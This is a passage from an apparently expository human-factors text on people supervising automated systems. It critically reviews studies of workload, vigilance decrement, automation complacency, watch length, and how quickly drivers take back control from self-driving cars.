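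In a team, those people may get no relief. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) reports an experiment with 240 people in 40 teams. Each team had three drivers and three lookouts in a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Everyone searched for targets such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian. The lookouts also matched shapes on a tablet, a task that stood in for continuous military monitoring. Each team made four 16-minute drives: one without help, one with self-driving vehicles, one with a system that alerted the leading lookout to targets, and one with both aids.

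The team rated its workload after each drive on an updated version of the NASA-TLX, from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Drivers, no help | Drivers, automated vehicles | Lookouts, no help | Lookouts, automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 52 | 46 | 64 | 64 |
| Physical demand | 28 | 15 | 24 | 25 |
| Effort | 50 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| Monitoring one's own performance | 58 | 39 | 56 | 56 |

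The drivers' load fell, but the lookouts' did not. Drivers with their hands free could have taken over more of the search, but if they did, the lookouts felt no benefit. The demand of communicating stayed between 66 and 70 for both groups in every drive.

The target alerts did not help the lookouts much either, whose mental demand was 63 with the alerts alone. This is limited evidence against such alerts, because only one lookout in three received them, and that person had to confirm targets on an extra tablet in every drive. The shape-matching task continued regardless of the alerts. Stevenson concludes that designers should balance the load across the team, which seems right, although this experiment did not test an aid that took over the lookouts' continuous work.

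The drivers' last rating, the demand of monitoring their own performance, fell by almost 20 points, and this drop is also hard to interpret. The researchers had told the drivers of the automated vehicles to stay attentive and be ready to take back control. The drop could mean that the drivers felt welcome relief or that they had stopped paying attention. Designers can't tell which from a workload rating, so those who care about readiness have to test the takeover itself.

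### Helping the part of the mind that is busy

An aid is more likely to help if it supports the mental capacity that the job overloads. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several partly separate mental capacities, such as those for seeing, hearing and acting. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same capacity.

Researchers at the University of Central Florida tested this idea on 60 undergraduates who operated a simulated ground robot. The students steered it along a route, looked for armed people in its video feed and reported changes on a map. Two of the three tasks were visual, and steering was fairly easy. A sound marked each map change for 31 students, while the other 29 had a robot that could drive itself.

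Students reported 64% of the changes correctly with the sound on and 44% with it off. Automatic driving raised the figure only from 44% to 48%. Neither aid affected how many armed people the students spotted.

But the students who heard the alerts also rated their work as harder. They averaged 74 for effort and 65 for time pressure, against 62 and 51 for students with automatic driving. The researchers suggest that the sounds made students aware of changes they would otherwise have missed without knowing it, so they tried harder to catch them. Heart measurements suggested a lower load in the automatic-driving group, which the researchers took as a sign that those students had disengaged. A designer who chose the aid with the lower workload score would have picked the one that barely helped. Reducing workload is worthwhile when it is too high, but people can also report a low workload because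 they have stopped noticing what they should be doing.

Touch can also reduce the demands on a supervisor's eyes. At Cranfield University, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 people to monitor a simulated car and drone, each of which travelled by itself until up to three other vehicles converged on it. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants used only screens, only a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or both.

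Workload ratings were higher for monitoring the drone (5.4 to 5.8) than for monitoring the car (4.6 to 4.8). They did not differ significantly whether participants used screens, the vest or both. But with 18 participants, the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so it does not establish that the vest adds no workload.

The vest raised people's ratings of their own situation awareness. For the drone, the average score was 16 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether the screens were on or off. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for hazard awareness in this kind of monitoring.

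Self-ratings cannot fully support that claim. People who receive only a few vibrations may feel well informed because they do not know what they are missing. Participants also reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order. Those answers would have been a better test, but the published analysis covers only the ratings.

The awareness score overlaps with workload because researchers calculate it by adding ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracting ratings of demand. With screens alone, the score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car, and the rise in rated demand accounts for slightly more than that difference. So the findings that drones are harder to monitor and that people monitoring them were less aware are partly the same result. The vest looks promising as an addition to a screen, particularly since people rated their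 understanding highest when they had both. It still needs testing in long sessions where hazards are rare, because these trials were short and a sound warned that hazards were coming.

### Too little to do

Textbooks often draw the relation between demand and performance as an upside-down U, with poor performance at both ends and the best in the middle. The curve goes back to an experiment published in 1908, in which Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks to train mice to choose between two boxes. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. The experiment only weakly supports a claim about people in control rooms, since it varied the strength of a punishment and measured learning.

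The curve is also difficult to test. Unless someone says beforehand where the peak is, almost any result will fit on one side of it or the other. In the Florida study, the students with the alerts reported a higher workload and also performed better, which the curve could explain if everyone had started on the underloaded side of the peak. The researchers considered this explanation but thought it unlikely because the workload ratings were already high. The curve doesn't give a designer a workload level to aim for either. Hooey and colleagues accept that both overload and underload exist, but say that defining their boundaries objectively remains a challenge.

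In *Attention and automation*, Mark Young and Neville Stanton argue that underload can be at least as bad for performance as overload. They propose that this is because a person's attentional capacity shrinks to match a lower demand. If so, a driver whose car has been steering itself has less attention available when the automation fails and the work suddenly increases.

Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator. *How low is too low?* reports that the first experiment had 30 participants, who drove manually, with adaptive cruise control, with automatic lane-centring, and with both. *Malleable attentional resources theory* (Young and Stanton, 2002) describes how such an experiment can separate capacity from workload. A secondary task measured how much attention driving left free, and a camera recorded where people looked, so the researchers could compare the number of correct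 answers with the time spent looking at the task. Some levels of automation clearly reduced workload, and people also gave fewer correct answers per second of looking. In a later experiment, Young and Stanton found that this decline came within the first minute, although they had expected capacity to take longer to adjust.

Answers per second could fall because drivers' capacity has shrunk or because they are using less of it. Drivers with little else to do can look at the secondary task for longer and may have no reason to hurry. The difference matters in an emergency, because people can increase their effort when they see a reason to but could not use capacity they had temporarily lost. The speed of the decline fits either explanation. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a driver is fully prepared just because the automation has been on for only a minute or two.

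A job with few events can also feel demanding, which complicates any account of underload. People who watch for rare signals often describe the work as hard and stressful. In the nuclear experiment, students under management by consent gave detecting changes a higher instantaneous rating than checking the plant or carrying out responses, though all three ratings were low. A supervisor with a utilization of 15% could therefore be bored or straining to concentrate. Extra tasks may help a bored supervisor but could make matters worse for one who is already concentrating.

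### The 70% guideline

Designers often treat a utilization of about 70% as the upper limit for a supervisor. The usual source is *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain. Their participants redirected simulated cruise missiles in flight, and performance declined when people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

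Some limit below 100% makes sense for almost any supervisor, because requests arrive unevenly and some must wait while the supervisor handles others. The 70% figure is less general because it comes from one kind of task on one interface. A supervisor whose requests can wait for hours might manage at 90%, while one who must answer several alarms within seconds could fall behind at 40%. The guideline also sets no minimum, so it can't be used to judge whether a job has too little work.

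The utilization guideline can badly mislead a planner who applies it to an average. If the packing company gives its supervisor 30 machines rather than ten and the workload triples, average utilization rises from 24% to 72%, which is close to the guideline. But a typical shift now has three fault hours, and each contains 70 minutes of work, more than fits in the hour, even if the faults never coincide.

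Applying the guideline to the busiest period is a reasonable way to identify jobs that need a closer look. With ten machines, the fault hour is already over the limit at 87%. If the company grouped related alarms so that 40 became ten, and a colleague took half of the calls, the figure would fall to 67% and the supervisor would still have the same amount of time to diagnose the fault. The company should then test that hour in a simulator, starting with its first ten minutes.

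## Planning for long periods of watching

The supervisor of the ten packing machines had seven quiet hours in an eight-hour shift and spent them mostly watching. A planner has to decide how long one person can do this before somebody else takes over. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, based on Norman Mackworth's experiments. In later experiments, detection declined within 20 minutes on some tasks but held steady for 45 minutes on others, so the planner also needs to know what causes the decline.

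### What Mackworth measured

During the war, airborne radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss contacts late in their patrols. Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to study the problem. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps. The participant sat alone for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. Each half-hour contained 12 of these signals, about one in every 150 movements, and the gaps between them ranged from under a minute to ten minutes.

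*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, counts Mackworth's 1948 work among the first major laboratory studies of vigilance. His participants caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours, and performance fell only slightly after that.

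A person who misses a jump may have been unable to tell it from an ordinary step, or may have half noticed it and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each observation gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal. The amount varies because the thing observed varies and because the watcher's perception and judgement are noisy. Real signals give more evidence on average, but an ordinary event sometimes gives more than a real signal does. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cutoff called the response criterion.

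Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from ordinary events, in units of their common standard deviation. If both kinds of evidence follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of signals the watcher reports, the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary events the watcher wrongly reports, and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The invented figures below show three ways the same watcher could go from catching 85% of faults to 64%.

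| Watcher | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Later, less sensitive | 64% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Later, more cautious | 64% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Later, not paying attention a quarter of the time | 64% | 4% | 2.1 |

A manager who recorded only missed faults could not tell these cases apart. Recording false alarms too would help identify a more cautious watcher, who raises far fewer of them. It would help less with the inattentive watcher, who is as sensitive as ever three-quarters of the time and reports nothing the rest of the time. The formula combines these two states, so its result looks like a loss of sensitivity.

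Watchers can have good reason to become more cautious about reporting signals. On Mackworth's dial, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 89 false reports every half-hour alongside ten correct ones, so someone who discovers during the watch how rare the signals are can reasonably demand more evidence before reporting one. This is a bad policy for a supervisor if a missed fault is a thousand times worse than a false alarm. An employer can reduce this caution, for example by not penalising people who stop a machine needlessly, but that would not help a watcher who can no longer tell a fault from normal operation.

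### Rival explanations

Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that watching for rare signals is hard work. Their resource theory holds that it uses up a limited supply of attentional capacity faster than the supply can recover, so detection falls. The theory fits the strain that people report on such watches and the steeper decline in detection when they must also hold something in memory. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still calls resource theory the dominant explanation.

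Other psychologists blame underload, in which people have so little to do that they get bored and their minds wander. In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a version in which people's capacity for attention stays constant, but they gradually lose control over it and more of it goes to daydreaming.

Peter Hancock, a human-factors psychologist, argued in 2013 that laboratories cause much of the decline in vigilance by giving people tedious displays and no control over events. Two drone simulations support his argument. In the first, participants got worse at spotting threat warnings over about half an hour. The decline disappeared in the follow-up, where participants could destroy each threat with a mouse click.

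Extra tasks might help a bored watcher but not an exhausted one, so a planner needs to know whether boredom or depletion makes detection fall. Researchers could make the watching harder and compare how fast detection falls. The fall should be steeper if depletion is the cause and shallower if boredom is. Lower detection throughout the watch would do little to distinguish the two, since a harder task lowers detection from the first minute. They could also offer an unexpected bonus late in the watch. A bored person should recover at once, while someone whose capacity has run out should need a rest. Researchers would test Hancock's view by keeping the signals and their timing the same and changing only the display, or what people can do about what they see.

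Defenders of resource theory can explain away most unfavourable results by saying that a depleted person compensated with extra effort. To rule that out, they would have to state beforehand how fast capacity drains and how much of it effort can replace. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) similarly describes the theory as the most popular account, but at best a qualitative and vague one.

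Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, show what a quantitative model looks like. Their participants played cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds a new set of four three-digit readings appeared, and the participant pressed the space bar if the readings seemed to come from malicious activity, which averaged 510, and not from normal activity, which averaged 490. One set in five was malicious. The model gives the chance that a person responds "yes" as

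*P*(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((*R* − κ) / τ) + φ × π.

Here *R* is the average of the four readings, κ is the person's cutoff, τ is the error in the person's estimate of the average, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The person's attention lapses on a share φ of the sets, and during a lapse they guess "yes" with probability π. The model can separate lapses from poor judgement because an attentive person errs mostly when the average is close to the cutoff, whereas a guesser is as likely to be wrong about an obvious case as about a close one.

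The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute task done by 180 people. The hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which could be chance. In their model, however, lapses appeared to rise from 5% to 7% of the sets, and people appeared to become less inclined to guess "yes". Based on the averages, these two changes would add only one or two misses per hundred signals. People's estimates also became slightly more precise, which would have offset some of the harm.

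Better precision is hard to explain with a theory that capacity drains over time, though it may just reflect practice on an unfamiliar task. The task also lasted twelve minutes, with a signal in every fifth set, which is very different from a night shift in a control room.

McCarley and Yamani's earlier *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* tested 99 young adults on a visual task and found more caution, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity over time. Later studies found a smaller role for sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found changes in caution, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes a clear fall in detection to the same changes. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered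 replication, also traced most of the decline to caution and lapses.

Much of this research comes from one circle of collaborators, but *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a separate team's reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, has the same two mechanisms in its title. If the pattern holds for real supervisors, someone late in a watch can still recognise a fault about as well as before, but is more often inattentive when it appears and, when attentive, needs more evidence before reporting it. That would be fairly good news, since habits of checking and reporting are probably easier to change than a person's capacity to recognise faults.

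### Watching a car that drives itself

Supervising automation resembles Mackworth's test in that failures are rare and come without warning. At Texas Tech University, 60 licensed drivers sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car kept its lane and speed on a straight, foggy road. Every two or four seconds they passed a car stopped at a junction, which stayed in view for about a third of a second. Drivers had to press a button when a stopped car stuck out into the lane, which about one in 19 did. These cars represented hazards the automation could not detect. The stopped cars alternated between left and right for half the drivers and appeared on a random side for the rest.

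Drivers' detection dropped from the first ten minutes to the second ten, then stayed roughly level. It was better throughout when the cars came more slowly or on a predictable side. The drivers rated the work as demanding and became more distressed.

The researchers concluded that drivers were overloaded, but the most direct test of this was inconclusive. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest, as resource theory predicts, yet with only 15 drivers in each condition, the differences in decline were not statistically significant. Almost any theory would predict the lower detection rate in the harder conditions, because people had to make twice as many split-second judgements.

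False alarms fell as well, so the drivers had become more cautious. The practice drive may have caused this, because nearly twice as many of its cars were dangerous. Calculated sensitivity also declined, which the researchers took as further evidence of depletion. But Gyles and colleagues point out that guessing during lapses violates the assumptions behind the usual measures of sensitivity, including the one these researchers used.

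The Texas researchers also counted the decline as evidence against Hancock, since their scene moved and looked like a road. But identical grey Audis emerging from fog, 15 or 30 a minute, are still quite close to a laboratory display. A real driver may go for months without meeting a hazard that the car fails to handle, and 40 minutes of frequent signals cannot show how well that driver is watching. The study still makes it hard to believe that a realistic view alone keeps people attentive.

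Drivers rated their workload similarly in all the conditions, although they missed more hazards in the harder ones. If people do not notice that they are doing worse, planners should be wary of letting them decide when they need relief.

### Two hours with four drones

A simulation at the University of Central Florida came closer to a supervisor's mixture of duties. For two hours, 131 students looked after four drones that chose their own routes. Something needed attention about twice a minute. The two most important jobs were counting diamond symbols on an image and checking whether the automation had marked the enemy tanks correctly. In both, the automation recommended an answer, which the student confirmed or changed. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and about 87% for the other.

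The students still counted fairly well in the second hour, but they got worse at checking tanks, which required finer visual judgement. With the less reliable automation, their accuracy on the tanks stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable automation, the decline was shorter. The students also ignored more images after the first 45 minutes.

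The late recovery provides evidence similar to what the unexpected bonus would provide. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearly at the end of their routes, and they improved without a rest. Low motivation seems to have been a large part of the problem. The researchers still favour depletion as the explanation, with a last burst of effort making up for the shortfall. But they had designed the job to be undemanding, and students rated its workload at 40 or below out of 100, so if their capacity was draining, it drained slowly.

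The timing is less certain than it looks because each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few hard ones could produce a dip in accuracy. Even the counting scores fluctuated during the first hour.

Students accepted the automation's advice on the tank images less often as time went on. The researchers had expected the opposite, that tired students would accept it more often to save effort. Students with the less reliable automation may have learned that it was often wrong. But acceptance also fell among students whose automation was right 87% of the time, even though agreeing with it would have been easier. The researchers suggest that assessing the advice had become an extra chore, which students stopped doing. A planner who assumes that fatigue makes people trust the machine too much may therefore overlook the risk that they will reject good advice.

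### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants had almost no work. They supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The vehicles planned their own schedules, sometimes imperfectly.

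Participants were distracted for almost half of the time, and their ability to stay focused on the task declined over the session. According to the paper's abstract, reaction times also "generally decreased", which literally means that people responded faster as they paid less attention. That is possible, but the researchers may have meant that reactions got worse, so the wording is too ambiguous to support a decision about shift length.

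The best performer gave the task at least part of their attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. MIT News reported that operators performed better "with a little distraction", but the experiment does not establish this because the researchers varied how often the system needed input, not how distracted people were. Capable people may have finished the necessary work and had time left to be distracted.

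The more convincing explanation is Mastracchio and colleagues' account of the runner-up, who switched back to the task periodically and paid just enough attention to help the automation when necessary. The length of each absence can matter more than the total. Someone who looks at the screen for one minute in every three is distracted for two-thirds of the shift, but never for more than two minutes at a time. If a fault takes ten minutes to become harmful, they always see it with at least eight minutes left. Someone who is distracted for only a third of a four-hour shift, but in a single block of 80 minutes, would miss any ten-minute fault that started in the first 70 minutes of that block.

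The strategy fails when faults must be corrected quickly. If a fault allows ten seconds, a person who looks up for one minute in every three will see it too late about 61% of the time, even if they need no time to understand or correct it. The success of distracted participants is therefore not good evidence that the strategy is safe for supervising a car.

*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis from the same research group, seems to describe the same experiment or a very similar one, so the two are not independent evidence. Hart found that people kept themselves much busier than the task required and were about equally busy at every level of assigned work. The extra activity helped them find and destroy targets but interfered with the automated tracking of those targets. A bored supervisor may therefore intervene when the system would do better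 alone, which is one source of the harmful interventions counted in the earlier comparison of supervised and unsupervised machines.

Hart also found that people who kept more of their attention on the task performed better, especially at tracking. Her top performers either concentrated extremely hard or timed when they switched their attention. This suggests that people can perform well despite distraction if they manage it well, but that distraction itself doesn't help.

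### Complacency without fatigue

A fresh, alert supervisor can still miss a failure because they have stopped checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), in which participants did three jobs at once in a simplified flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 56% or 88%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others.

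After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Overall, the first group caught about a third of the failures and the second about four-fifths. Both groups did the same work for the same length of time, so fatigue does not explain the difference. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures well whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were not hard to see.

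In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to where people direct their attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and a person who has seen the automation behave consistently attends to the tasks that seem to need it more. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

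However, missed failures do not prove complacency. Neville Moray, who studied how operators sample their instruments, objected that someone who checks a gauge exactly as often as its failure rate warrants will still miss some failures between checks. Before calling a supervisor complacent, an experimenter or accident investigator needs to know both how often the supervisor checked and how often they should have.

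Fading attention and complacency need different remedies, and planners can easily treat the wrong one. Shorter watches may help a person whose attention fades over an hour, but they do little about complacency, because the colleague who takes over has worked with the same reliable system for just as long. A complacent supervisor needs fewer competing tasks and a reason to expect failures, such as seeing some. The Florida results also suggest that overreliance can fall as fatigue rises, since students' accuracy on the tanks declined while they were accepting the automation's advice less.

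### How long a watch should be

The time before detection starts to fall varies considerably between tasks, so this evidence does not support a fixed limit on watching time. The tasks differ in too many ways to show what determines the timing.

| Task | Length | Time between items to judge | When detection or accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's dial | 2 hours | 1 second | By the second half-hour |
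| Sets of network readings | 12 minutes | 1.5 seconds | No clear fall |
| Cars stopped at junctions | 40 minutes | 2 or 4 seconds | By the second ten minutes |
| Tank images, less reliable advice | 2 hours | About 2 minutes | After 45 minutes |
| Counting diamonds | 2 hours | About 2 minutes | No lasting fall |

In another simulated drone mission, which lasted four hours, performance began to fall after 15 minutes and levelled off by 45 minutes under both high and low workload. Cummings and her colleagues had not settled on a limit after their own four-hour study either. New Atlas reported that they would next study shift duration and the best period for an operator to work.

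Choosing the right people may not solve the problem. In the Florida simulation, personality did not predict performance. According to New Atlas, conscientious people in Cummings's research stayed the most alert but also hesitated the most about firing a weapon. Individual differences may also affect which remedies work. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, found that alerts could help operators who were often distracted but might not suit those who could stay focused.

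The shape of the decline can help planners decide how long each watch should be. If Mackworth's figures applied, people would catch an average of 84% of signals in half-hour watches, 79% in one-hour watches and 76% in two-hour watches. Cutting a watch from two hours to one would therefore gain three percentage points, and cutting it to half an hour would gain five more. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection rate stayed close to its starting level.

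But short watches mean more handovers, and the process operators Bainbridge described spent 15 to 30 minutes getting a feel for the plant before they took charge. If each relief needs 15 minutes, a half-hour watch takes 45 minutes of paid time, or 1.5 people per post, compared with 1.125 for a two-hour watch. With half-hour watches, the owner would pay a third more in wages to catch eight more signals in every hundred, and a new person would take charge four times as often.

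Those percentages come from people watching a pointer on a blank dial, and an organization will struggle to measure its own. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, it needs about 250 failures early in the watch and another 250 late in it. A plant with one real failure a month would take more than 40 years to collect that many. It can insert failures on purpose, but if supervisors expect several an hour, they may not watch the way they do on an ordinary night. A trial like this should at least run past the planned length of the watch and record false alarms as well as misses. Participants should not be told when it will end, because people tend to perform better when they know they are nearly finished.

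Any watch length is provisional until there is better evidence, but half an hour is a reasonable starting point where people must judge something every few seconds. For slower processes, limiting the time between checks may be more useful than limiting the length of the watch. If a fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous, a rule that somebody checks the process every five minutes is easier to follow, and for an inspector to verify, than an instruction to stay attentive for two hours.

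## Setting how fast a person must be able to take over

If a fault takes ten minutes to become dangerous and somebody checks the process every five, that person has at least five minutes to deal with it. To check whether that is enough, a designer can break the takeover into steps, time each one and compare the total with the time available. The designer can then define "ready" as a requirement that an inspector can test, for example that 99 supervisors in 100 begin the right action within four seconds of an alarm.

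### The steps of a takeover

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, look in the right place, understand the problem, choose a response, act, and then stabilise the system. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* describes a similar sequence for drivers, who must perceive the warning, process it, gain situation awareness, decide what to do, and get their hands and feet back to the controls before intervening. The steps can overlap, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while still looking around.

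Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second. It sounds an alarm 210 metres from a stationary obstacle, which leaves 7 seconds before impact. Now suppose a cooling pump stops in a chemical plant, and the vessel it cools will overheat in 20 minutes. The times for each step below are invented.

| Step | Driver (seconds) | Plant operator (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 0.5 | 1 |
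| Looking in the right place | 0.5 | 2 |
| Understanding the problem | 1.0 | 6 |
| Choosing a response | 0.5 | 2 |
| Acting | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stabilising | 2.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **16** |
| **Time until harm** | **7** | **20** |

The driver's figure for stabilising assumes hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 75 metres. At full speed the car would cover that distance in 2.5 seconds. Without braking it would crash 7 seconds after the alarm, so the driver has a time budget of 4.5 seconds to start braking. The operator's time budget is 16 minutes, after subtracting the four minutes the vessel takes to respond to a second pump. Driving researchers usually count the budget up to the collision itself, so their figure would be 7 seconds, including the last 2.5 seconds, when it is too late to stop.

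The driver and the operator both have about a fifth of their time left over. For the driver that is 1.5 seconds, which is too short for a second attempt. For the operator it is four minutes, which is long enough to phone a colleague or try another pump if the first one doesn't start.

A late start also makes the driver's manoeuvre harder.

| Braking starts after | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
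|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 150 metres | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 120 metres | 3.8 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 90 metres | 5.0 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 60 metres | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 30 metres | 15 m/s² |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 8 or 9 m/s². A driver who starts braking after five seconds needs nearly all of that, and one who starts after six will hit the obstacle.

### How long drivers take

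*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control, nearly all of them done in simulators. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or from the hazard if there was no alarm, to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The 520 average times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

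The researchers also compared conditions within the same experiments.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Handheld device, against none | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Visual task with hands free, against no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Request to take over, against no request | −0.58 seconds |
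| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 second |

The figure for closed eyes comes from five studies at most. There was no consistent effect of age.

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. With time to spare, people check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take control, so a slow response may be a careful one. Takeover time therefore depends on what drivers think they need to do as well as on how fast they can act. It also depends on practice, and most of the studies had each person take over several times. Their averages may not apply to someone who has to take over only once a year, for whom each takeover is much like the first.

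In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without time pressure. Their 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the automation until it signalled them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Claims Journal (2017). Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

Nobody had a reason to hurry, so the longest of these times, 25.7 seconds, does not show that anyone needs that long in an emergency. But the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so they can hardly have surprised the drivers. Somebody who has been reading for an hour might be slower. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers suggest that designers should look at the range of times, not just the average.

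Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times. Half of the drivers respond within 2.7 seconds, but one in 20 takes more than 5.8 seconds and one in 100 takes more than 8. With the motorway budget of 4.5 seconds, about 14% of drivers would start braking too late, even though the average takeover time is 1.5 seconds under the budget.

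Nobody has measured the slowest takeover times well. Experiments with urgent hazards tend to exclude drivers who never reacted from the average, and many had only about 20 participants, too few to show how long the slowest driver in a thousand takes. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot support general guidelines on safe time budgets, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

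*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a more recent review of 100 articles, differs from the earlier analysis more in the recommended budget than in the average takeover time. It treats the budget as the takeover time plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre safely and comfortably. Across ten experiments, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, close to the earlier figure, and the budgets that the experimenters recommended added an average buffer of 6 seconds, for a total of almost 9 seconds before the vehicle reaches the obstacle or other limit. The review also cites evidence that 7 seconds, a common choice in experiments, may be too short for many drivers.

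Even 9 seconds may be too short. The recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, but in eight of the eleven experiments it lists, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If an experiment tests only 4 and 7 seconds, finding that 7 works better does not show that 7 is enough.

The time budget can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and time the request accordingly. This could work for a motorway exit, where the need for a takeover is known well in advance. But it can't give a slow driver more than 7 seconds if the sensors first detect an obstacle 210 metres away.

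Takeovers on real roads appear to be faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were presumably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a car owner reading a newspaper would take over.

### First response and good control

Many experiments stop timing before the driver has done anything difficult. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, drivers had 5 seconds' warning, and timing ended when they pressed a "takeover" button. A driver who presses it has noticed the warning but may not know about a lorry in the next lane. A fast response can even be a bad sign, since several studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with short time budgets braked or steered quickly but violently.

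Good control takes longer, and how much longer depends on the decision. According to *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, earlier research suggests that drivers in simple traffic can steady the vehicle within a few seconds, but that tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, benefit from more time. Its experiment therefore compared takeover requests that gave drivers 5 seconds with requests that gave them 50.

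Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, timed the later part of the takeover, from the driver's first control input to when the car had passed the hazard or stopped. In a simulator, 38 drivers each met two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking a lane. Before each takeover, drivers either had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory test in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

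With no other task, this part of the takeover took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the blocked lane. Neither the conversation nor the memory test changed these times significantly. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard matters more than the driver's secondary task, because the driver must keep adjusting to a moving pedestrian but can plan once for a stationary vehicle.

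Two features of the study weaken the comparison of hazards. The pedestrian always came earlier in the session, so drivers may have responded faster to the blocked lane because they had practised. Timing also continued until the car stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard, so a driver who braked gently to a halt could record a long time without doing anything wrong.

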